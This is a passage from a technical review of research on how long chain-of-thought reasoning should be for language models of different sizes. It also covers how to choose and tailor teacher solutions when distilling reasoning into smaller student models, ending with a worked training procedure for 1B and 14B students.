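The last row drops Wu and colleagues' assumption that noise is unrelated to capability. They base that assumption on their own small models, the smallest and largest of which were about equally good at setting up sub-problems. If stronger models are also much less noisy, the prediction can reverse. For small $\sigma$, the best number of steps is approximately $T/(M\sqrt{2\sigma})$, so a stronger model should write more steps only if noise falls to less than about a quarter of its previous level each time capability doubles.

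The direction of these predictions is more trustworthy than the numbers. With an error rate of $T/(NM)$ per step, the expected number of wrong sub-answers over $N$ steps is always $T/M$, so splitting the task would help very little. A model with $T = M/2$ would succeed half the time in a single step, and at most 61% of the time with any number of steps, even without noise. Written reasoning improves accuracy on GSM8K by far more than that.

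Wu and colleagues extend the argument to other error curves, as long as errors fall with more steps at a diminishing rate. But for these curves they prove only that a lower bound on the best number of steps falls as capability rises, so the best number itself might not fall.

### Models trained only to add

To test the theory, Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with five to nine layers to add up long lists of digits, keeping only the last digit of each result. The problems had 12 to 80 additions, and the solutions covered 1 to 12 of them per step. For example, a solution to $1+2+3+4+5+6+7$ can take six steps of one addition each or two steps of three. A special token before the solution specified the step size, so the researchers could control the solution's length.

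Accuracy usually rose and then fell as the number of steps increased. The best number of steps was lower for models with more layers and higher for problems with more additions. The best step size was also larger on harder problems, which agrees with the version of the theory in which noise grows with difficulty.

One model, tested on problems with 24 additions, was 96% accurate with five steps, 94% with eight, 89% with twelve and 68% with twenty-four. Reinforcement learning then made the model choose five steps more and more often. Five was the shortest length reported for this comparison, so these scores don't show whether too few steps would also lower accuracy.

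Wu and colleagues also varied the training data. On problems with 32 and 64 additions, a six-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length for its size beat a nine-layer model trained on a mixture of lengths. The length of the training solutions evidently matters a lot, but this result doesn't show that the two models need solutions of different lengths. Showing that would require training each model separately on the length that is best for the other.

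### Do larger released models need fewer steps?

Wu and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the hardest level of MATH, using 30 randomly chosen questions per model. They collected 60 solutions to each question and varied their length by changing the complexity of the worked examples in the prompt. They counted each line as a step. The length with the highest accuracy fell from 14 steps for the 1.5B model to 4 for the 72B model. For the 72B model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than the longest ones.

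This is a large difference, but the measurement is coarse. The team grouped the solutions into bins five lines wide, so the best lengths for the smallest and largest models are only about two bins apart. The team also acknowledges that the bins contain different mixes of questions. If easy questions tend to get short solutions, short solutions will look more accurate than they would on a fixed set of questions. The same trend also appeared on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test.

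Reinforcement learning gives further evidence because it adjusts each model's reasoning toward a length that works. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (Gan, Hao and Liu, 2026) used it to train models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Within each family, the larger and more accurate models ended up with shorter reasoning. Five reinforcement learning algorithms led to similar final lengths for the same model and task, so the choice of algorithm probably doesn't explain the pattern.

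Gan and colleagues give a different explanation from Wu and colleagues. They compare reasoning to fitting a statistical model. A chain that is too short underfits the problem, and one that is too long overfits the details of the question's wording. In their theory, larger models do better with shorter chains because they are more prone to overfitting. The experiments support the predicted chain lengths but don't show that overfitting causes them.

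At least one result goes against a general rule that stronger models need less reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) capped the number of reasoning tokens on HiToM, a test of reasoning about what people believe others believe. An 8B Qwen reasoning model did best with a limit of 1,000 tokens, and a 32B one did best with 2,000. However, this is only one pair of models, and the 32B model did best with 1,000 tokens on another test of the same type. A token limit also cuts reasoning off instead of making it more concise.

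### Reaching the same prediction from the number of choices

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, start from the number of possible answers. They argue that a model trained on $D$ examples, choosing among $m$ options, makes errors at a rate proportional to

$$m^{2/d} D^{-1/d}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of independent directions in which the model's internal representation of the text varies. Options are harder to tell apart when there are more of them, so it can help to split one large choice into several choices, each among fewer options.

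Suppose a problem has $K$ possible answers and the model reaches one through $n$ choices with $m$ options each, so that $K = m^n$. Adding up the errors of the individual choices gives a total proportional to $n K^{2/(dn)}$. This is smallest when

$$n^* = \frac{2}{d}\ln K, \qquad m^* = e^{d/2}.$$

For example, with 1,000 possible answers and $d = 3$, the total is 100 for one step, 12.6 for five steps and 15.8 for ten. The best number of steps is between four and five, with about 4.5 options at each step. This number grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, so squaring the number of answers doubles the best number of steps.

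Nadgir and colleagues account for capability through $d$. They suggest that a larger model's internal representations capture more of the relevant directions, which raises $d$ and lowers $n^*$. The theory of Wu and colleagues also predicts that $n^*$ falls as capability rises, but this argument is weaker than the rest of the derivation. In the error formula, a larger $d$ makes each choice less accurate when there is plenty of training data, which is odd for a more capable model. The benefit of capturing more directions has to come from something the formula leaves out.

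Their experiments don't test this prediction either. They used different prompts to vary the reasoning length of Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K and MATH-500, and of DeepSeek-V3 on AIME problems. Errors were generally lowest at an intermediate length, although the hardest group of AIME problems had no clear optimum. They did not compare models of different sizes on the same problems, and they cite Wu and colleagues for the effect of size. The two papers therefore make two theoretical arguments, but share most of their evidence that larger released models need fewer steps.

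### Harder tasks need more steps

The evidence about difficulty is more consistent. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) tested 15 models on ten tasks that they could describe as finite-state machines. This let them vary the number of moves the machine must make separately from the number of states it can be in, each of which is a kind of difficulty. For example, deciding whether 00110 contains an even number of 1s needs five moves, one for each digit, but only two states.

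For each task and model, the researchers looked for the answer length at which accuracy peaked. On average, this length correlated at 0.80 with the number of moves and 0.23 with the number of states. The correlation with moves was at least 0.60 for every model reported, while the correlation with states ranged from −0.88 to 0.84. Long reasoning seems to help mainly by letting a model keep track of a sequence, not just because a problem is complicated.

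Harder questions also favoured longer reasoning in ordinary mathematics. Gan and colleagues found that a 7B Qwen2.5 model settled on longer reasoning for harder levels of MATH. Wu and colleagues estimated the best reasoning length for individual MATH questions and found that its correlation with difficulty was 0.57 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.30 to 0.47 for four larger models. Part of this correlation could be an artefact, because only a few of the 60 solutions to a very hard question are correct, and one lucky success at an unusual length can make that length look best.

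Even so, models don't reliably choose a suitable length for their reasoning. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that models lengthened their reasoning appropriately when easy questions got slightly harder, but not consistently for more difficult questions. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) looked for the earliest point at which a model's reasoning led to the correct answer. By this measure, mostly the same problems needed more steps across different models, but the full length of a model's reasoning was a poor guide to difficulty.

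Most of these studies have a further problem, because a model that goes wrong tends to keep writing. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sampled several answers to the same question. On maths tests, the answer with the shortest reasoning was on average 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate than a random one, depending on the model. Across all tests, the answer with the longest reasoning was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than a random one. *When2Think* (2026) likewise found that wrong answers with extended reasoning often ran up to the length limit.

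In such cases, the error may make the reasoning longer, so stopping the model earlier would not necessarily help. The addition experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set the step size themselves. It is therefore better evidence that too many steps cause errors, although its models and task are much simpler.

### Can both findings be true?

The distillation experiments tested which text a student can learn from, while the answer-time experiments tested how many steps a finished model should write on a fixed task. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 students of 7B and above did better after training on long CoT in Li and colleagues' experiment, while the best number of steps for the original instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models fell with size. These results don't contradict each other, because the training changed the models.

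Part of the conflict also comes from the word "simple". Adding seven numbers one at a time uses the simplest steps but produces the longest solution. "Weaker models need simpler reasoning" could therefore mean that they need easier steps, and so more of them, or that they need a shorter text. Wu and colleagues warn that a small model may struggle with solutions designed for a large one, in their theory because the steps are too big. The teacher-size results fit this explanation, because the 3B teacher that suited the smallest students slightly better often spelled out its calculations in the printed examples.

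Stronger models also attempt harder problems. In the formula with fixed noise, the best number of steps depends on $T/M$, so a model that is twice as capable should write the same number of steps on problems that are twice as difficult. Qwen2.5 32B's gain from long CoT came almost entirely from competition problems. A stronger model can therefore need fewer steps on a given problem and still benefit more from long reasoning across a whole set of tests.

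But a fine-tuned student imitates the solutions it was trained on, so their detail also affects how many steps it later writes. Wu and colleagues' theory therefore implies that weaker students should train on solutions with more and smaller steps. Chen and colleagues' maths results suggest the opposite, but that trend is fragile and GPT-4o's higher levels did not reliably contain more steps, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks.

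The amount of training could explain some of the remaining difference. Each addition model trained on about 6.4 million solutions (25,000 updates with 256 solutions each), so it had ample practice with every step size. Chen and colleagues' students trained on at most several thousand different solutions, three times each. A weak student might do best with small steps once it has learned to write them, but a few thousand examples may be too few for it to learn how.

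Some distillation results do match the answer-time theory. On Multistep Arithmetic, a task much like the addition problems Wu and colleagues used, the advantage of long CoT shrank as Kajitsuka and colleagues' student models got larger. But on Object Counting, long CoT had no advantage at any model size, so the results don't match the theory on all simple tasks.

The theory fits long CoT in competition mathematics less well, because checking work and making new attempts don't divide the task into smaller steps. A student model that learns to check its work effectively would behave more like a model with lower noise, which can benefit from more steps even as it becomes more capable.

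Some evidence suggests that training can change the best length in this way. Lee, Rush and Vafa found that reasoning models had longer best lengths than ordinary instruction-tuned ones. Their reasoning models included four that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. The 8B Llama version solved 87.3% of problems that involve following a pointer around a circular list, while Meta's instruction-tuned model of the same size solved 33.8%. Here the stronger model does better with more text. Length is measured in tokens, so the extra text could be more steps, longer steps or repeated checks.

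A direct test would train pretrained models of several sizes on the same addition problems, with a script setting the number of steps in each solution. Each model would train on either a few thousand or several million solutions, and the researchers would then control how many steps it writes. If the reconciliation is right, small models might do best with short solutions after little training, but after enough training they should need more steps than large models do. The reconciliation would be wrong if stronger models still did best with more steps on the same problems after all the models had learned to set up the steps equally well. Nobody has yet run this experiment, so the reconciliation is still only a plausible explanation based on separate studies.

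## How should reasoning data be chosen for a given student?

A developer can choose better training solutions without knowing exactly why small students do worse with long ones. The simplest methods change the proportions of long and short solutions. Others score each solution by how the student responds to it, and the most closely tailored methods start from text the student generated. Tailoring usually takes more computation, so a developer needs to compare its gains with those from a simpler change, such as switching to a better teacher.

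### Mixing long and short solutions

Li and colleagues proposed Mix Distillation to address the long CoT gap. It has two versions: Mix-Long, in which a fifth of the training solutions are long and the rest are short, and Mix-Large, in which a fifth come from a large teacher and the rest from a small one. They reasoned that small students learn best from text resembling their own, and that a mixture resembles it more than long or large-teacher solutions alone do. The table shows the average over their five maths tests.

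| Training solutions | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Long only | 40.3 | 32.5 |
| Short only | 43.4 | 33.1 |
| Mix-Long | 45.9 | 35.1 |
| Large teacher only | 39.7 | 32.8 |
| Small teacher only | 39.4 | 31.2 |
| Mix-Large | 45.8 | 34.7 |

Each mixture gave better results than either of its two components alone. Qwen scored 2.5 points higher with Mix-Long than with short CoT. Solving three more AMC problems accounts for 1.5 of those points, but the student also gained 3.7 points on the much larger MATH test.

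However, Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the mixed runs used different training settings. On each processor, the ordinary runs updated the student after every 2 solutions and the mixed runs after every 20. With two passes over $N$ solutions, a single processor would make

$$\frac{2N}{2} = N \quad\text{updates in an ordinary run and}\quad \frac{2N}{20} = \frac{N}{10} \quad\text{in a mixed run.}$$

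These students generally lost accuracy during training, so a run with a tenth as many updates could look better only because it lost less. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 7B student on large-teacher solutions with the larger batches, and it matched or beat Mix-Large on MATH-500.

That test covers only Mix-Large, and only a 7B student, which already learned better from the large teacher than from the small one. Lan and colleagues provide a more direct check on the 3B students, because they trained with every method for three passes in batches of 32. These are averages over their seven tests:

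| Training solutions | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Long only | 32.3 | 27.7 |
| Short only | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Mix-Long | 34.6 | 28.6 |
| Short first, then gradually more long | 34.1 | 26.5 |
| Mix-Large | 39.1 | 31.5 |

At equal batch sizes, Mix-Long performs between short CoT and long CoT. Replacing a fifth of the short solutions with long ones lowers performance by 58% of the gap between short and long CoT for Qwen, and by 71% of the gap for Llama.

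One likely reason is that when a fifth of the solutions are long, they make up much more than a fifth of the text. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Qwen 3B's answers were about six times as long after training on long CoT as after training on short CoT. If the training solutions differed in length by the same ratio, long CoT would make up about 60% of the tokens in a one-to-four mixture. For long CoT to make up only a fifth of the tokens, about one solution in 25 would have to be long.

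Mix-Large still scores slightly higher than short CoT here, by 1.3 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama. Lan and colleagues don't report separate scores for the large and small teachers, so one teacher alone might have done as well as the mix. Introducing long solutions gradually didn't help either student, although Boizard and colleagues, using far more data, got good results from training on short answers first and then long ones. For a 3B student with a few thousand problems, the evidence favours short CoT over Mix-Long.

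### Teachers between the two styles

A mixture contains very long solutions and very short ones, with nothing in between. Lan and colleagues' MI-Distillation produces the intermediate kinds by averaging the parameters of two teachers with the same architecture. If $\Theta^{\text{Ins}}$ are the parameters of an ordinary instruction-tuned model and $\Theta^{\text{Thi}}$ those of a reasoning model, the blended teacher is

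$$\Theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\Theta^{\text{Ins}} + (1-\lambda)\,\Theta^{\text{Thi}}.$$

A parameter that is 0.10 in the first model and 0.20 in the second becomes 0.14 when $\lambda = 0.6$. The two models were Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B. The solutions became steadily shorter as $\lambda$ increased.

The team had teachers with different values of $\lambda$ solve each of 7,500 MATH problems, removed incorrect solutions, and kept the one that best suited the student. To score a solution, they have the untrained student read it and compute two numbers for each token. The first is its surprisal, $S_i$. The second, $U_i$, is the total probability the student gives to tokens it considers more likely than the actual one. The solution's score is

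$$\text{SeqLSS} = \frac{\sum_i S_i\,(1-U_i)^{4}}{\sum_i S_i},$$

and the solution with the highest score goes into the training set.

For example, suppose the student gives two tokens a probability of 0.2 each, so both have a surprisal of 1.61. For the first token, only one alternative was more likely, with a probability of 0.3, so the token's weight is $0.7^4 = 0.24$. For the second, the more likely alternatives had a total probability of 0.7, so the token's weight is $0.3^4 = 0.008$. The first token counts about thirty times as much because its more likely alternatives had less total probability.

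The score's formula mostly rewards familiarity, although Lan and colleagues describe it as a balance between new information and familiarity. Surprisal appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the score is a weighted average of $(1-U_i)^4$. A solution consisting only of the student's own first choices has $U_i = 0$ throughout and gets the maximum score of 1, even though the student would learn almost nothing from it. The new information must therefore come mainly from the pool of candidate solutions, which stronger models wrote.

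The method still gave the best averages. Qwen 3B averaged 40.2, which is 2.4 points above short CoT and 1.1 above Mix-Large. Llama 3B averaged 32.9, which is 2.2 points above short CoT and 1.4 above Mix-Large. Most of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 seems to come from selection. Students trained on a single blend scored between 58.7% and 63.5%, compared with 62.2% for short CoT and 66.2% for the selected solutions.

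The scoring rule has less support. When choosing from the same candidates, random selection averaged 44.0 over five tests, selection by perplexity (a measure based on average surprisal) averaged 44.9, and SeqLSS averaged 47.1. Most of the lead over perplexity comes from one test, Minerva; on the other four, SeqLSS leads perplexity by 1.0 points and random selection by 2.4. The main comparison also leaves out the students' scores before training, so it doesn't show whether even the best method improved the students.

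### Ranking solutions by rank and surprisal

A better score would also mark down solutions that are too familiar. In January 2026, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, proposed one called the Rank-Surprisal Ratio (RSR). They argue that a useful solution contains tokens to which the student gives a low probability but still ranks among its top candidates. The rank of a token is 1 if it was the student's first choice, 2 if it was the second, and so on. For a solution with tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_T$,

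$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_t \min(\text{rank}(w_t),\,100)}{\sum_t \text{surprisal}(w_t)},$$

and a lower ratio is better. The cap at 100 prevents a few bizarre tokens from dominating the sum.

The next table applies the formula to three invented solutions of four tokens each.

| Solution | Probabilities | Ranks | Sum of ranks | Sum of surprisals | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too familiar | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.54 | 7.4 |
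| New but plausible | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.15 | 1, 2, 1, 3 | 7 | 4.31 | 1.6 |
| Too strange | 0.9, 0.01, 0.5, 0.002 | 1, 12, 1, 60 | 74 | 11.62 | 6.4 |

The familiar solution does badly because its surprisal is very low, and the strange one does badly because its ranks are very high. Selecting for low surprisal alone would favour the familiar solution, and selecting for high surprisal would favour the strange one.

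To test the ratio, Yang and colleagues had 11 reasoning models (the teachers) solve the same 5,000 maths problems, then fine-tuned five base models (the students) on each teacher's solutions. They repeated the process three times with new solutions. The table shows scores for six of the teachers and three of the students, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 3B |
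|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |

The best teacher depends somewhat on the student. R1 is nearly the best of the 11 teachers for the 14B student but only seventh for the 3B one. Across the five students, RSR had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the scores after training, where 1 means a perfect ranking of the teachers. The correlation was 0.49 for average surprisal, 0.23 for the teacher's own score and 0.01 for the teacher's size.

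This success depends partly on the cap. With a cap of 50 instead of 100, the correlation falls to 0.70, not much better than the 0.65 for a simple quality score that uses word frequencies and ignores the student. A cap of 500 gives 0.82. Each correlation is based on only 11 teachers.

The results also suggest that the best choice of teacher depends less on the student than the paper's emphasis on suitability implies. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus is the worst teacher for all five students and GPT-OSS-120B the second worst. Qwen3-4B-Thinking comes within a point of the best teacher for all five, so a developer who always used it would lose very little. A separate test used RSR to choose among six teachers for each student, based on 200 solutions from each teacher. RSR selected Qwen3-30B-Thinking every time, which was the best choice for three students and within two points of the best for the other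 two. RSR can evidently identify a good teacher from a small sample of solutions, but doing well on this test didn't require matching different teachers to different students.

RSR can also choose among individual solutions. Yang and colleagues collected 33 solutions to each problem, three from each teacher, and kept the one with the lowest ratio. The 14B student then scored 78.6, compared with 70.2 for random selection and 77.4 for the best single teacher. The 3B student scored 34.8, compared with 27.9 and 34.2. Over all five students, RSR selection beat the best single teacher by about half a point on average, so most of its benefit comes from avoiding bad teachers. It also required generating 165,000 solutions to use 5,000.

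Every teacher in this study wrote long CoT, so the results don't show whether RSR could choose correctly between long and short solutions. The results also may not transfer to other subjects. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested RSR on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Across four students and two tests, RSR beat selection by plain likelihood in only three of eight comparisons.

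### A quicker test of the teacher

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, suggest a way to choose a teacher that uses less computation because it doesn't require generating full solutions. Each candidate teacher rephrases a sample of problems in at most 100 tokens, and the developer picks the one whose rephrasings have the lowest average surprisal for the student. In their maths experiment, in which each teacher answered the same 1,000 questions, teachers whose rephrasings had higher average surprisal produced worse students.

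This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that low surprisal is a weak guide to choosing data. For Qwen2.5 7B, solutions from Magistral-Small had lower surprisal than those from Qwen3-8B (0.55 versus 0.65 per token) but led to a lower score (47.6 versus 52.0). However, the two tests measure surprisal on different kinds of text. All the rephrasings of a problem have the same content, so their surprisal mostly reflects how familiar the teacher's wording is to the student. In a full solution, low surprisal can also mean that the student can already use the method. The rephrasing test therefore can't identify a teacher whose wording is familiar but whose solutions add nothing new, so a developer should use it only to choose among teachers that are clearly better than the student.

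Jin and colleagues' full method, SFTProbe, also selects problems. The teacher first writes only the start of each solution. SFTProbe uses the student's loss on those tokens to estimate how difficult and varied the problems are, then generates full solutions for the ones it chooses. A 7B student trained on 5,000 of these solutions matched OpenThinker-7B, which had trained on 89,000, and the process took one fifty-third of the time. SFTProbe's solutions came from QwQ-32B, while OpenThinker used an existing collection, so the teacher may account for some of the gain.

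### Shortening solutions for one student

Selection can only choose from what the teachers wrote. Several methods from 2026 instead have the student help produce its own training text.

In *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep only the opening part of each long solution. They ask the student whether the first half gives it enough information to solve the problem. If it does, they try a shorter opening, and if not, a longer one. They halve the range each time, so they can locate the cut in a 64-sentence solution after six questions. The student then writes the rest of the solution itself, and the team keeps the result if the answer is correct.

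After training on shortened solutions from R1, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 39.6 on four maths tests, compared with 36.0 after training on the full solutions and 31.8 before training. The corresponding scores for Qwen3-8B were 51.1, 48.3 and 47.5. This is one of the few comparisons that include the baseline, and both students ended above it. But for Qwen2.5, four AIME problems account for 3.3 points of the shortened solutions' 3.7-point lead. On MATH-500, which has many more problems, it scored 75.8% with the shortened solutions and 75.6% with the full ones.

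*BRIDGE*, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), directly trains a student to compress reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B first learns to restore teacher solutions whose steps are out of order or missing. Reinforcement learning then rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. Finally, for problems it still gets wrong, the student learns to rewrite the teacher's full solution more briefly. Its GSM8K score rose by 11.29 points over the original model, and its answers became 27.4% shorter.

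Yu and colleagues found that once the student saw the teacher's solution, it could produce at least one valid short version for 550 of 568 problems it had failed. They conclude that much of the solutions' length is unnecessary wording. But a student that sees the solution also sees the answer, so compressing the solution is far easier than solving the problem. The reinforcement learning could also have improved the student without any change to the teacher's text.

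### Correcting the student's own work

The most tailored methods begin with the student's attempts. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, by Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), classifies the student's failures before the teacher responds. The student attempts each problem five times. If at least three attempts are wrong and at least 80% of the wrong ones give the same answer, the method treats the error as a fixed misconception, and the teacher addresses it from different angles. If at least three are wrong but their answers vary more, the teacher supplies a complete solution framework. If only one or two are wrong, the teacher makes the smallest possible correction.

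The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes five corrections of one failed attempt by the student. Among the correct ones, the method keeps the one whose first eight sentences after the error are most probable for the student, because the student has to learn these steps in place of its mistake. Zhu and colleagues compared this method with two controls that used the same problems and one solution per problem. Scores are averages over five maths tests.

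| Training solutions | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher solves the problem without seeing the student's attempt | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| Random choice among correct corrections | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| Correction with the most probable first steps | 79.0 | 80.0 |

Writing corrections adds less than a point for either student, while choosing among them adds 2.4 points for Llama and 1.0 for DeepSeek-Math. The averages had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 points in repeated training runs on a larger set, so the gain from choosing is probably real for Llama but less certain for DeepSeek-Math.

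Corrections aren't automatically better than ordinary solutions, and successful tailoring evidently depends on details that are easy to get wrong. When the teacher used a single prompt for every kind of failure, Llama scored 72.9, three points lower than when it was trained on the teacher's ordinary solutions. Scoring the whole correction instead of its first eight sentences gave 77.3.

Li, Shi and colleagues use a similar idea in ReDiST, a method for questions with supporting documents. The student writes four drafts, and the method keeps the best one. A larger model then edits that draft, and is given the correct answer only if the draft was wrong. Finally, a frozen copy of the student is given the question, the documents and each version in turn, and the method selects the version that makes the copy most confident in the correct answer.

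They trained Qwen3-8B on questions from MuSiQue and also tested it on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar test it had not trained on. The scores are the percentage of answers that were exactly correct.

| Training material | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| Student's own correct solutions | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| Best of the student's own drafts | 55.2 | 57.7 |
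| New solutions that ignore the drafts | 55.4 | 48.3 |
| Edited drafts (ReDiST) | 58.4 | 68.6 |

On MuSiQue, ReDiST beats plain answers by only 2.2 points, which is about the standard error with 1,000 test questions. On the unfamiliar test, it leads by more than 20 points. New solutions from the same editing model do nearly as well as ReDiST on MuSiQue but far worse on the unfamiliar test. Testing only on MuSiQue, the training task, would miss most of the difference between these methods.

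Showing the answer helped in this case. When Li, Shi and colleagues stopped repairing the failed drafts, the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 68.6% to 62.6%. Lee and colleagues found that showing a teacher the answer harmed solutions in mathematics but not on knowledge tests, so the type of task may explain the difference.

Nearly all the students in these experiments have 3 to 8 billion parameters. The methods may help a 1B student more, because ordinary teacher solutions suit it less well, or they may fail because its own drafts contain too little worth keeping.

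### When the student writes and the teacher scores

Apart from BRIDGE, these methods all produce a fixed training set. On-policy distillation, like BRIDGE's reinforcement learning, lets the text change as the student learns. The student writes a solution, and the teacher reads it and computes how probable each token would have been in its own writing. Training then makes the student less likely to write tokens that the teacher considers improbable. In one common version, the loss is the average over the student's own solutions of

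$$\sum_t \log \frac{P_{\mathcal{S}}(w_t \mid x, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})}{P_{\mathcal{T}}(w_t \mid x, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})},$$

where $P_{\mathcal{S}}$ and $P_{\mathcal{T}}$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the token adds only 0.18 to the sum. If the teacher gives it 0.03, it adds 3.0. The feedback therefore concentrates on the places where the student departs from what the teacher would accept.

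This method addresses exposure bias, since the student practises continuing its own text, including its mistakes. It also doesn't force the student to reproduce everything in a long solution. But it needs the teacher's probabilities, so it is also hard to use when the teacher is a private model or splits text into different tokens than the student does. The student must also generate new solutions throughout training.

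A very weak student may write drafts so poor that the teacher's feedback on later steps is of little use. Zhu and colleagues mention Speculative Knowledge Distillation, which addresses this by interleaving text from the student and the teacher. The prefix method of Liu and colleagues does something similar in a fixed dataset, where the teacher starts each solution and the student finishes it.

These advantages are a reason to try on-policy distillation on a small student, but they don't show that it works better than training on well-chosen solutions. The main experiments on prefixes, corrections and edited drafts compare only fixed training sets. A fair comparison would use the same starting student, teacher and problems for both methods, and the same total computation, including the computation used to generate text.

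### Can a strong student learn from a weaker teacher?

A small teacher is cheaper to run, so a developer might want to use one even for a large student. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-14B scored 76.8 after learning from a 4B teacher, 0.6 points below its score with the best of the 11 teachers and 10 points above its score with GPT-OSS-120B.

However, that 4B teacher was stronger than its student, despite being smaller. It scored 87.3 on the same tests, well above the student's score even after training. No student outscored its teacher after training in any of the 55 combinations. The result shows that a small reasoning model can teach a larger base model, but not that a strong student can learn from a weak reasoner.

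Li and colleagues' 3B model is a better example of a weak teacher, and every student of 7B or above did worse with it than with the 72B teacher. These students had instruction tuning and could already write good short solutions, so they had little to learn from a small model's short solutions. A weak model that writes long CoT might still be useful if the student learns to check its work and try again, and then applies its own knowledge. Kopiczko and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since extra solutions from a 0.6B reasoning model hardly helped their 7B student.

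A student's own solutions are an intermediate case. In the ReDiST experiment, training Qwen3-8B on the best of its own drafts raised its score on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 51.6% to 57.7%, without any text from a stronger model. The student did have outside help, because the training set included the correct answers. Still, selecting the best drafts made them more useful than new solutions by the editing model.

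### A worked procedure for a 1B and a 14B student

Suppose a developer wants to train a 1B and a 14B instruction-tuned model for the same maths task. The first step is to measure both models before training, with the same prompt and length limit they will have when deployed. Besides accuracy, it helps to record the average answer length and the share of answers that finish. The development test should be large, because the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points with 500 problems and 1.6 with 2,000. The developer should also set aside a final test, because picking the run with the best development score means that score overstates how good the model is.

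If the student is already close to the teachers on the task, training is unlikely to help. Kajitsuka and colleagues' 30-point rule is a rough first check for this. Otherwise, the developer prepares short, long and mixed solutions to the same problems, at two data sizes. Luo, Li and colleagues' results suggest 8,000 and 32,000 examples, because their 1.5B student regained its baseline score between those sizes.

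The runs should have equal numbers of updates. With batches of 32, eight passes over 8,000 solutions and two passes over 32,000 both give

$$\frac{8{,}000 \times 8}{32} = \frac{32{,}000 \times 2}{32} = 2{,}000 \text{ updates.}$$

This removes the problem that affected Mix Distillation, but it doesn't equalise computation, because an update on long solutions processes several times as many tokens as one on short solutions. If computation is the constraint, the developer should also train on short CoT for longer or with more problems. Scoring saved copies of the student from each run shows whether its score is still rising or has begun to fall.

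Each student then needs six runs. The following scores are invented, but they resemble the patterns in the studies.

| Student | Before training | Short, 8,000 | Short, 32,000 | Mixed, 8,000 | Mixed, 32,000 | Long, 8,000 | Long, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 30 | 29 | 33 | 26 | 31 | 19 | 28 |
| 14B | 55 | 54 | 57 | 53 | 61 | 50 | 66 |

With 8,000 solutions, the developer should not train either student on any of this data. With 32,000, short CoT is best for the 1B student and long CoT for the 14B one. The 1B student's score with long CoT is still below its baseline but has risen by nine points, so a larger set might be worth trying if more solutions are easy to produce. If many of that student's answers don't finish, the developer should investigate that first. The developer should also repeat the closest comparisons with new random seeds, since a three-point lead from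 one run could be luck.

Longer answers also cost more every time someone uses the model. If $P$ is accuracy and $T$ is the average number of tokens per answer, each extra correct answer from long CoT costs

$$\frac{T_{\text{Long}} - T_{\text{Short}}}{P_{\text{Long}} - P_{\text{Short}}} \text{ tokens.}$$

For the 14B student in the table, long CoT adds 9 percentage points. If its answers are 2,800 tokens longer, each extra correct answer requires about 31,000 more tokens. That may be worthwhile for difficult engineering calculations but not for homework exercises. Another option to compare is using the extra tokens to generate several short answers to each problem and taking the most common result.

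Tailoring the solutions further is worthwhile only after the developer has chosen between short and long ones. For the 14B student, the developer could collect 200 long solutions from each of several teachers, rank the teachers by RSR, and train on solutions from the top two. For the 1B student, a sensible first experiment is to collect several correct short solutions to each problem and compare selecting among them by likelihood with selecting at random. If likelihood selection doesn't beat random selection by more than the variation between runs, the random dataset is the better choice because it is simpler. The developer should then test the best version of each student on the final test and on a related task absent from its training data.
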